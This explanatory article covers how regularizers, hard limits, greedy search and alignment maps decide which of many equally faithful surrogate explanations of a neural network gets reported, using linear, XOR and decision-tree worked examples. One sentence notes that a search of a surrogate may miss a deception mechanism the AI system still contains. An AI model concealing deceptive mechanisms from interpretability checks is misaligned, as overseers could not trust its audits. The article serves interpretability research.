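# How fitting procedures and regularizers choose which surrogate explanation of a neural network gets reported

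## Why a good fit leaves the choice of explanation open

A neural network maps inputs to outputs through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the numbers in that chain. A large network has billions of these numbers, and reading them gives a person little idea why a given input led to a given output. Researchers therefore often fit a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network or part of it, and read the surrogate as an explanation. A surrogate can be a short decision tree, a weighted sum of a few inputs, or a small subset of the network's own components.

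Suppose a bank uses a neural network to grant or refuse loans, and an analyst finds a decision tree with three questions that gives the same answer as the network for 95% of last year's applicants. A tree with three different questions may also match the network for 95% of applicants, so a good fit doesn't show that the network refuses people for the reasons in the first tree. Fit also can't determine which of the two trees the bank should show its customers. That choice depends on something else, such as the order in which the software tried the questions, or which tree seems to the analyst more like the way a bank decides on loans.

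### What a fit measures

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the usual scores: accuracy against the network's answers, mean squared error for numerical outputs, and local versions that count only inputs near the one being explained. Because each score depends on the inputs used, 95% fidelity on last year's applicants doesn't guarantee a close match on kinds of applicants missing from that group.

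Fidelity also measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, whether or not the network is right. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely imitated a network but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on those data. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the data, but not when the surrogate is meant to explain the network, including its mistakes.

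Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the surrogate to reach its outputs by the same internal steps as the network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the issue to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formal version called explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer closely match the network's.

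For example, a network might compute 2·x by computing 3·x in one hidden unit and x in another, then subtracting. The surrogate "double the input" has perfect fidelity on every input but contains neither of those steps. A tree or a weighted sum has no layers to compare with the network's, so we can test only whether it depends on the same inputs in the same way. Surrogates that replace pieces of the network can be held to the stricter standard of matching its intermediate steps.

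The gap matters most when someone concludes that a system lacks a mechanism because its surrogate lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who search a surrogate of an AI system for a mechanism of deception and find none. The system may still contain one, because it may compute the same outputs differently from the surrogate.

### The Rashomon set

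Many different models can have about the same error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the "Rashomon effect", after Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one incident. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression. Breiman gave three such equations with errors within 1% of each other, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

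Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a set that one can study. They fix a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collect every model in a class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. The same definition works for surrogates once the network's outputs replace the raw data as the target:

R(ε) = { g in G : L(g, f) ≤ min L(g′, f) + ε }, with the minimum over all g′ in G

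Here f is the network, G is the class of surrogates, and L(g, f) is the imitation loss, the average disagreement between g and f on the stated inputs. This version uses the best surrogate in the class as the reference. Fisher and colleagues mostly use a reference chosen in advance, because the best one is usually unknown.

Some definitions of the Rashomon set allow the objective to include a penalty on complicated models, as in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). For studying selection, it is better to leave the penalty out, because it removes well-fitting surrogates before anyone has compared them, which hides its influence.

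Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to the formula, so they fitted flexible models to imitate the scores and estimated the most and the least that a well-fitting model could rely on race and sex. This range contains COMPAS's own reliance on race and sex if at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on them to the same degree. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

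Unlike a single surrogate, the range does not depend on which algorithm an analyst uses to pick a model from the class. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that the news organisation ProPublica saw that race was important in an approximation to COMPAS and wrongly assumed that it was important to COMPAS itself. They add that the score's real dependence on race remains unclear.

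### Many surrogates of one network, and many networks for one dataset

Much of the literature on the Rashomon effect concerns a different multiplicity, in which many networks fit one dataset equally well. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes an experiment, run with 39 colleagues, on image classifiers, language models and medical systems. They trained each system several times, usually changing only the random starting weights. The copies had nearly identical test scores, but their results on stress tests, such as pixelated images, varied far more, sometimes ten times as much. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good networks.

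Separately trained models can also agree more on answers than on reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions. Its "surrogate" is an open model that stands in for a closed one. Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for the strength of the answer and 0.45 for how that answer shifted when the researchers deleted a sentence. The gap narrows once the comparison accounts for models agreeing on which answer is correct.

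Competing surrogates explain the same fixed network, which also supplies their training targets. Anyone with access to that network can query it on new inputs or examine its internals, and so can often find out which surrogate is right. This differs from the situation described in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), which concludes from Breiman's Rashomon effect that analysts would be unable to determine which model generated their data.

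More data of the same kind may not settle the choice of explanation. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found on five public datasets that the explanations of different well-fitting models varied a lot below 128 examples and converged as the sample grew. More data helps in this way when the extra examples contain new combinations of inputs. If two inputs coincide in every example, adding more such examples leaves the candidate explanations as far apart as before.

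### Where selection happens

A selection rule is everything that turns a Rashomon set into one reported surrogate. Rudin and colleagues write the typical fitting problem for interpretable models in a form that shows where much of the selection enters. With the network's outputs as the target, it reads:

minimise L(g, f) + C · penalty(g) over g in G, subject to hard limits on g

The analyst first chooses the class G and any hard limits, such as a tree of depth three or a weighted sum of at most five inputs. These choices exclude some surrogates, however well they fit. A penalty, or regularizer, makes some surrogates score worse than others without excluding any, and the constant C sets how much fidelity can be given up for a lower penalty. Even a tiny C can decide which surrogate is selected when many fit equally well, because their losses are equal and only the penalty ranks them.

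The formula doesn't specify how to search for the best fit. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that standard ways of building trees and local explanations are heuristics, with no guarantee of finding the optimum. A greedy tree builder, for instance, picks the question that helps most at each step and never revisits it, so it can miss good trees that begin with a different question. For small problems, researchers can list whole sets of near-optimal trees and see which ones the search missed. Many searches also need a starting point, often determined by a random seed, and a way to break ties, which may just be the order of the columns. The analyst may then have several fits and report one.

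Selection is systematic when it favours the same kind of surrogate on every run, as a penalty does, and arbitrary when the result varies with an irrelevant detail such as the seed or the column order. Rerunning the fit with new seeds can expose arbitrary selection, because the explanation changes, but it can't expose a systematic error. A penalty that pushes towards the wrong explanation does so on every run, and the runs agree because they share that penalty. Olah built a small case in which a sparsity penalty and one repeated training example produced a surrogate that had memorised the example, though the network had not.

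### A worked example: one input that copies another

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is 2·x1, so x2 has no effect. In all the available data x2 equals x1, as happens when a table records the same quantity in two columns. An analyst fits a linear surrogate, g = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and wants to read each weight as the importance of its input.

Because x2 = x1 on every data point, the surrogate's output is (w1 + w2)·x1. The mean squared error is therefore (w1 + w2 − 2)² times the average of x1². It is zero for every pair on the line w1 + w2 = 2, including (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (100, −98), so these pairs all have perfect fidelity and the data give no basis for choosing among them. At ε = 0 the Rashomon set is this whole line, and a small positive ε widens it to a strip.

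A hard limit on the weights leaves only part of the line. Forbidding negative weights leaves the segment between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Allowing only one nonzero weight leaves just the two endpoints, which are opposite explanations of the network.

If we add a penalty of C·(w1² + w2²) and let C shrink towards zero, the fit approaches (1, 1), the point on the line with the smallest sum of squares (2, compared with 4 at either endpoint). The reported explanation is then that both inputs matter equally, which is wrong about the network. Because the minimum is unique, every run that reaches it gives this same explanation, whatever the seed.

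An absolute-value penalty, C·(|w1| + |w2|), is instead the same for every non-negative pair on the line, because the weights add up to 2. It rules out (2.5, −0.5) but leaves the whole segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) tied. A small change of units breaks the tie. If someone rescales the second column so that x2 = 1.1·x1 in the data, perfect fidelity requires w1 + 1.1·w2 = 2. The penalty is then 2C for using x1 alone and 2C/1.1, or about 1.82C, for using x2 alone, so the reported explanation puts all the weight on x2, the input that the network ignores. A factor of 0.9 instead of 1.1 would have put all the weight on x1. Under the squared penalty, the change to 1.1 only moves the weights to about (0.90, 1.00).

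Gradient descent with no penalty starts from initial weights and reduces the error in small steps. The slope of the error here is always the same for w1 and w2, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. From (3, 0), the sum must fall from 3 to 2, so each weight drops by 0.5 and the fit ends at (2.5, −0.5), where x2 appears to lower the output. A start at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the same point as with the squared penalty, and a random start ends at a point determined by the initial difference between the weights.

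Greedy selection adds one input at a time, choosing whichever reduces the error most. Either input alone reduces it to zero. If the software breaks ties by column order, the result is (2, 0) when x1 comes first and (0, 2) when x2 does.

All of these surrogates agree with the network on all the data. The last column of the table gives their outputs for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, an input that is not in the data. The network outputs 2 for this input.

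| Selection rule | Weights (w1, w2) | Apparent explanation | Output at (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanishing squared penalty | (1, 1) | both inputs matter equally | 1 |
| Absolute-value penalty | any non-negative pair with sum 2 | undecided | 0 to 2 |
| Absolute-value penalty, x2 = 1.1·x1 | (0, 1.82) | only x2 matters | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | x1 raises the output, x2 lowers it | 2.5 |
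| Greedy, x1 in the first column | (2, 0) | only x1 matters | 2 |
| Greedy, x2 in the first column | (0, 2) | only x2 matters | 0 |

In the original units, the error of any surrogate on the line is w2·(x2 − x1). When the two inputs are equal, this is zero for every surrogate, so no amount of the original data can distinguish between them. When the inputs differ, the error is zero only if w2 = 0. A single query to the network at (1, 0) is therefore enough to reject every surrogate on the line except (2, 0). Greedy selection with x1 first gave the right answer, but only because of the column order.

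If the two columns will always agree, all of these surrogates predict the network equally well, and the choice between them has no practical effect. The input (1, 0) matters to someone who needs to know what happens when the source of one column fails, or who has to say whether the network uses x2 at all.

One query is enough here because the class is so small. In richer classes, candidates can remain tied even after wider testing. *How far can observation take us*, a forum post on toy networks, tests parts of a tiny network that each reproduce the whole network's outputs on all four standard inputs. Noisy inputs and inputs far outside the training range still did not separate the two best candidates.

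## Counting every explanation of a small XOR network

The XOR function takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, and a network with a handful of units can learn it. A computer can list every candidate explanation of a network that small, which shows the whole Rashomon set rather than just the one member that a search happens to return. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) made such lists in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside networks, leave only one explanation of a given behaviour.

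### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

Researchers in this field work in one of two orders. In the first, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. They test the circuit by switching off the rest of the network and measuring the circuit's error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's, which is zero for a perfect circuit.

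To interpret a circuit for a logic function, we assign a logic gate to each unit, along with a rule for reading the unit's activations as 0 or 1. The mapping is consistent if, on every input, the value we read from a unit is the one its gate gives for the values we read from the units feeding it. A hand-made XOR network shows how much freedom this leaves. It has inputs a and b and two hidden units:

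h1 = max(0, a + b), h2 = max(0, a + b − 1), output = h1 − 2·h2

| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we read any activation above zero as 1, then h1 is an OR gate, h2 is an AND gate, and the output is "OR and not AND", which is XOR. We could also read h1 as 1 when its activation is exactly 1, and as 0 when it is 0 or 2. On that reading, h1 computes XOR and the output unit copies it. If we count the versions that swap 0 and 1, there are eight consistent ways to label the two hidden units.

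The output gate's function is also undetermined. "h1 and not h2" and "h1 XOR h2" differ only when h1 (OR) is 0 and h2 (AND) is 1, which never happens, so an output unit could compute either one and give the same results on all four inputs. The two identical columns in the linear example created the same kind of ambiguity.

### Positing an algorithm and then locating it

The other order, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network's activations for a place where it could be running. The usual test is the interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, copy an internal state from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. We then make the same swap in the algorithm, on the variable that supposedly corresponds to that state. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's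 output matches the algorithm's.

These swaps can create combinations that no ordinary input produces. In the hand-made network, copying h1 from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 1) sets h1 to 0 and leaves h2 at 1. The output is then −2, which we read as 0 if anything above one half counts as 1. An output gate of "h1 and not h2" predicts 0, but "h1 XOR h2" predicts 1, so the swap rules out the XOR gate. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, copying h1 gives an IIA of 16/16 for "OR and not AND", 15/16 for the version with the XOR gate at the output, and 11/16 for the claim that h1 already computes XOR.

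If we copy h1 and h2 together, the output depends only on the source input. The algorithm "compute XOR, then report it" therefore also scores 16/16, even though it has virtually no intermediate steps, so two different algorithms pass the intervention test perfectly.

### What the full count found

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in their trained XOR network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. Starting instead with only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are mappings with an IIA of 100% and no unnecessary units.

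The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when a network learned more tasks at once, presumably because the extra tasks put more demands on the same units. The problem also occurred beyond logic gates, in part of a handwritten digit classifier that contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The number of explanations doesn't measure how much they disagree. The eight labellings of the hand-made network are two different accounts, each in four versions that only swap the names of 0 and 1. Someone who wants to know what the network computes could treat the four versions of each account as one explanation, while someone deciding which units to edit cares more about the 159 placements than about the names of the gates. The ambiguity doesn't come from noise or a shortage of data, because the four inputs are the only possible ones.

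### Choosing one member of the set

Méloux and colleagues found that the obvious selection rule, taking the sparsest circuit, does not single out one explanation. The rule is systematic, and it removes circuits that are just smaller circuits with a harmless connection added, but different circuits can be equally small. Even a circuit with nothing left to remove can have several interpretations. In the hand-made network, both hidden units are necessary, and all eight labellings remain.

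Another rule is to stop at the first circuit with zero error. Which circuit comes first may depend on how the software numbers the units, so the choice is arbitrary. In a language model, nobody can list all the candidate circuits, and an automated search returns one without showing how many others it could have returned.

When an analyst chooses an algorithm first and then looks for it in the network, much of the selection happens before any measurement. If the analyst thinks of "OR and not AND", finds a placement with an IIA of 100% and stops, the score is valid but gives no information about the algorithms they didn't try. A single coherent account with a perfect score is also easy to accept.

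### Limits on the alignment map

The choice of how to read activations is a further selection rule. Suppose we allow only thresholds in the hand-made network, with high activations read as 1. This rules out the reading in which h1 computes XOR, because that reading groups 0 and 2 together and separates them from 1. It also rules out the versions that swap 0 and 1, leaving only one of the eight labellings. The network is unchanged, so the answer is unique only because we restricted the allowed readings.

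In larger networks, information about one variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between runs and map the result back. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. Because the map is fitted, restricting the class of allowed maps works like a hard limit on a surrogate.

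In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, when maps can be arbitrarily flexible, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under some fairly mild assumptions. One of the two main assumptions is that different inputs always give different activations in every layer, so the activations still identify the input. The other is that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, so a suitable activation exists for whatever output the algorithm predicts after a swap. A flexible enough map can then work much like a lookup table, connecting the activations that identify the inputs to the activation that produces the predicted output.

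They then tested whether a computer can find such maps in practice. One task was hierarchical equality, which means deciding whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, which here could only rotate or reflect the activation space, the IIA of two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer of a small network. An analyst would conclude that the relevant variables sit in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer pointed to the earlier ones. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Further tests suggested that even the non-linear maps were too small for it.

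The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect when the weights were still random. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

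That last result suggests that linear maps are the right choice. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this view but say they can't justify it formally. Their results on untrained networks are still a strong reason to run the same search on random weights as a control. Méloux and colleagues later proposed a broader approach in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and test it against explicit alternative explanations.

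Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear step to just two of the new coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they searched for an absurd grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but swaps along the direction they found did make plural verbs more likely. The activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the output towards singular or plural verbs. The map joins the two through a connection that the model doesn't use, so swapping the subject's gender also moves the activation along the direction for verb number.

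The same thing happened with an algorithm that a researcher might well believe. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the ones column to the tens. Sutter and colleagues looked for this carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of such sums right. They couldn't find it with rotations alone, but they did with the extra linear step. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of one in 18 + 11, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind worked well. But removing the two-dimensional subspace they had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the subspace for addition, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model could also represent the carry in some non-linear way that the search missed.

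### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues respond to their own results by raising the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. On this pragmatic view, each of the 85 perfect circuits is usable. They conclude that if understanding does require one true explanation, the field needs stricter criteria than it has now.

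Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop the pragmatic view in answer to the theorem about flexible maps. They accept the theorem and find it useful that a perfect alignment gives, in principle, perfect control over the algorithm's variables. They even grant that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much, because we usually want to know how a system will behave on untried inputs. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by an abstract rule of sameness, the child should also be able to compare arrows. An alignment that depends on a contrived map is unlikely to support such predictions, so Geiger and colleagues would choose which maps to allow by how well they work on new cases.

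This is a better selection rule than sparsity or search order, because the network's behaviour can count against an explanation. It would have caught one of the failures above, the non-linear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names, because the map's IIA was low on sentences with another set. The new cases have to differ in kind from the training examples, though, since the false grammar rule and the carry both passed tests on held-out examples. The carry also shows the limits of control as a standard, because an engineer can use the direction that the search found to change the tens digit, but would be wrong to say that the model uses that direction to add.

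Another objection is that toy networks are misleading. An XOR network has only four inputs to constrain its explanations, and real networks learn many tasks. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, training on multiple tasks reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had more of them. The counts from small networks don't show which effect is larger in a language model. The experiments on Pythia and Llama show that alignment maps remain ambiguous at larger scales, but they don't give a count.

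The last reply is that some of the multiplicity is harmless, because an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction. "Compute XOR, then report it" and "OR and not AND" are both true of the hand-made network, and the second gives more detail. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that interpretations are not unique for this reason. They propose comparing the sets of networks that could implement each of two interpretations, and calling the interpretations equivalent if the sets match. In practice, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no difference, the two networks get a score near 1.

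They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

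The method can establish that two networks work alike before anyone knows how either works, so it avoids picking one circuit from each. It doesn't determine which explanation to report, and it still needs a limit on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva point out that if every map is allowed and the interpretation has no intermediate steps, any circuit with the right outputs counts as an implementation.

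## Decision trees fitted to a network: depth limits and greedy splitting

Fitting a decision tree to a network requires only the network's outputs, whereas finding a circuit requires examining the network's internals, because a circuit consists of the network's own units. People read the tree to learn which inputs the network relies on and which of them matter most.

### Distilling a network into a tree

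The analyst collects a set of inputs and records the network's answer to each one. The tree starts as a single leaf that predicts the most common answer for every input. The algorithm then tries every available split, such as "income above 40,000 or not", and keeps the one that makes the network's answers most uniform within the two groups. It repeats this within each group until the tree reaches a limit on its depth (the number of splits between the top and the lowest leaf) or on its number of leaves.

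Purity is usually measured with Gini impurity. If the network outputs 1 for a share p of the inputs in a group and 0 for the rest, the group's impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 0.5 when half are 1. The gain of a split is the impurity of the original group minus the average impurity of the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

Each split divides the data, so an ordinary tree learner has few examples left at the lower levels. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995, addressed this by generating new inputs that satisfied all the conditions on the path to a node and labeling them with the network. It also changed the search by first expanding the leaf with the largest likely improvement in fidelity, and by allowing splits of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

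Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used only splits on a single feature. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs so that they could draw unlimited new inputs from any leaf's region. Their algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain and stops early if that gain is zero. They compared it with CART, the standard greedy method, on neural networks for three medical classification tasks. Their trees' fidelity, measured as an F1 score with a maximum of 1, was 0.956 against CART's 0.949 for breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 for skin disease, and 0.842 against 0.820 for prostate cancer.

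Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would build from unlimited data, provided no two splits tie. Even so, with 20,000 samples per split, repeated extractions from one diabetes-risk model agreed on only 67% of corresponding splits on average. More sampling makes the extracted tree more stable, but the greedy tree it converges to may not be the best tree of its size.

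### A useless input at the top of the tree

Suppose a network with three binary inputs, a, b and c, computes a XOR b and ignores c. The analyst has 100 data points, 25 for each combination of a and b. In each group, c happens to equal the network's output 15 times, so c agrees with the output on 60% of the data points, whatever a and b are.

The network outputs 1 for 50 of the 100 inputs, so the impurity before the first split is 0.5. The possible first splits compare as follows.

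| First split | Answers of 1 in each group | Impurity after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 25 of 50 and 25 of 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| b | 25 of 50 and 25 of 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 20 of 50 and 30 of 50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Greedy splitting therefore puts c at the top. The resulting tree repeats c, with a fidelity of 60%. Splitting next on a doesn't help. Among the 25 inputs with c = 1 and a = 0, for example, the network outputs 1 for 15, which is still 60%, so the gain is zero. The same is true for b and for the other groups.

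An algorithm that stops at zero gain, like the one from Bastani and colleagues, stops here, and its fidelity stays at 60% however deep we allow the tree to grow. An algorithm that accepts zero-gain splits splits on a or b next, but its fidelity is still 60% at depth 2. Yet a tree that splits on a and then on b has perfect fidelity at the same depth.

At depth 3, the algorithm that accepts zero-gain splits also reaches 100% fidelity. Once c and a are known, b determines the output, so the last round of splits makes every leaf pure. The resulting tree has eight leaves and splits on c at the root, whereas the best depth-2 tree reaches the same fidelity with four leaves and without using c. Someone reading the two trees would draw opposite conclusions about whether c matters.

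Both trees match the network on all eight possible inputs, so comparing outputs can't settle this. But the analyst can change c while holding a and b fixed, and see that the network's output never changes. The eight-leaf tree's output doesn't change either, because its two halves, one for each value of c, compute the same function. The tree correctly describes the network's outputs, but it is a mistake to read its layout as a ranking of the inputs.

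Better sampling only partly solves the problem. If the analyst generates new inputs in which c is independent of a and b, c loses its small advantage and all three inputs have zero gain. An algorithm that stops at zero gain then makes no splits. One that continues has to break the tie arbitrarily, perhaps by column order, in which case it finds the four-leaf tree if c is the last column and the eight-leaf tree if c is the first.

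### Scoring whole trees

Another approach is to compare complete trees instead of single splits. An optimal sparse tree minimises

error + λ · (number of leaves)

where the error is the share of inputs on which the tree gives the wrong answer, and λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the inputs to be worth adding. In the XOR example, the main candidates score as follows.

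| Tree | Leaves | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no split | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + λ |
| c only | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 2λ |
| a, then b | 4 | 0 | 4λ |
| c, then a, then b | 8 | 0 | 8λ |

The tree with a and b is best for any λ below 1/6, and above that the best tree has no splits. No tree containing c is best at any value of λ, so here a full search with a leaf penalty avoids the greedy mistake.

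It does so only because c is a weak decoy. If c agreed with the output on 95% of inputs, the tree that uses c alone would score 0.05 + 2λ, which beats 4λ whenever λ is above 0.025. A full search would then choose that tree on every run. The tree would imply that the network relies only on c, an input it ignores, and its 5% error would make this explanation look good.

The penalty also affects which trees count as near-optimal. Suppose we keep every tree that scores within 0.02 of the best. In the original example with λ = 0.01, the best score is 0.04 and the cutoff is 0.06, so the eight-leaf tree, at 0.08, doesn't qualify. With λ = 0.005, the cutoff is 0.04 and the eight-leaf tree scores exactly 0.04, so it qualifies. Its fidelity is 100% in both cases. Programs that list near-optimal trees generally include the leaf penalty in the score they compare with the cutoff.

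### Listing all the good trees

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list a complete Rashomon set for decision trees. Their program, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece and calculates the lowest score that any completion of a partial tree could reach. If that score is above the cutoff, the program discards the partial tree and all its completions. It also saves a lot of memory by storing shared subtrees together.

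On Monk2, a small artificial dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score in roughly 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees. Fitting greedy trees and other standard models to many subsets of the data produced about 20,000 trees, but most scored outside the 10% range. On the COMPAS dataset of criminal records, with λ = 0.005, about a trillion trees scored within 15% of the best, too many to hold in memory.

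Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up the guarantee of a complete list for speed. For each possible split, their program PRAXIS estimates how good the rest of the tree could be, and skips the split if the estimate is worse than the cutoff. To make the estimate, it tries each next split, completes the tree greedily below it, and follows the split that gives the best tree. This lookahead is enough to solve the XOR example, because after a split on *a*, the greedy completion picks *b* on both sides.

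The table gives run times for trees of depth 5 within 3% of the best score, with λ = 0.02. A dash means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. SORTeD is another exact program, from 2026.

| Dataset | Binary features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 65 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Diabetes | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
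| Churn | 472 | 35 seconds | – | 34 hours |
| News | 196 | 10 minutes | – | 32 hours |
| Higgs | 84 | 40 minutes | – | – |

With λ = 0.003, the number of trees PRAXIS found ranged from 124 on a version of the diabetes data to 99 billion on the Christine benchmark. A reader who sees only one fitted tree cannot tell whether there are about a hundred alternatives or billions.

In the main comparison, PRAXIS recovered on average at least 98% of the trees in the set for every dataset. With smaller values of λ, the figure fell to between 87% and 94% on Monk2. Greedy completions are probably a poor guide on Monk2 because, as with XOR, the label depends on how the inputs combine. It is determined by whether exactly two of the six attributes take their first value.

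Even an exact program can select among trees without its user noticing. Heile and colleagues found that SORTeD sometimes returned fewer trees than it should have, which they attribute to a step that deletes duplicate columns. If "at least 16 years of education" and "income of at least 70,000" hold for exactly the same people in the data, the program arbitrarily keeps one and omits every tree that uses the other.

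All these trees were fitted to recorded outcomes rather than to a network's outputs. The programs would work the same way on a network's outputs, but the counts could be very different. Recorded outcomes contain noise, which limits how accurate any tree can be, while a fixed network gives the same output for the same input every time.

A full list is mainly useful for checking whether a claim holds across all the good trees. With it, Xin and colleagues could calculate exactly, for every feature, the range of importance that Fisher and colleagues had estimated for race and sex. In a survey about accepting coupons for a bar, how often people went to bars was the most important information in all the good trees. In the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important in some good trees, but their importance varied widely. A single greedy tree gives only one importance value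 per feature, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

### Reading importance from height

Analysts often treat the top of the tree as the most important part. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, states the assumption that inputs appearing "high and often" in a surrogate tree have high importance in the model. This held in Hall's simulated example, where the data depended on only four of twelve inputs and the tree prominently displayed those four.

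The XOR example shows how it can fail. In the eight-leaf tree, c is the highest input but appears only once, while a or b appears four times at the bottom, so c ranks first by height and last by frequency. Such disagreement is common in a full tree, since each level has twice as many splits as the one above.

Gini importance, a popular numerical alternative that adds up the gains from all the splits on an input, does no better here. In the perfect four-leaf tree, the split on a has zero gain and the splits on b account for all the gain, so a appears irrelevant. If the tree splits on b first, b appears irrelevant instead, though the network depends on both inputs equally.

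*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem also arises with AND, a simpler function than XOR. Suppose the output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The Gini impurity starts at 0.375. Splitting on x1 lowers it by 0.125, and then splitting on x2 lowers it by 0.25. Gini importance therefore rates x1 half as important as x2, while ranking inputs by their height in the tree puts x1 first. Both rankings are wrong, because the inputs play identical roles and the tree could equally well have started with x2.

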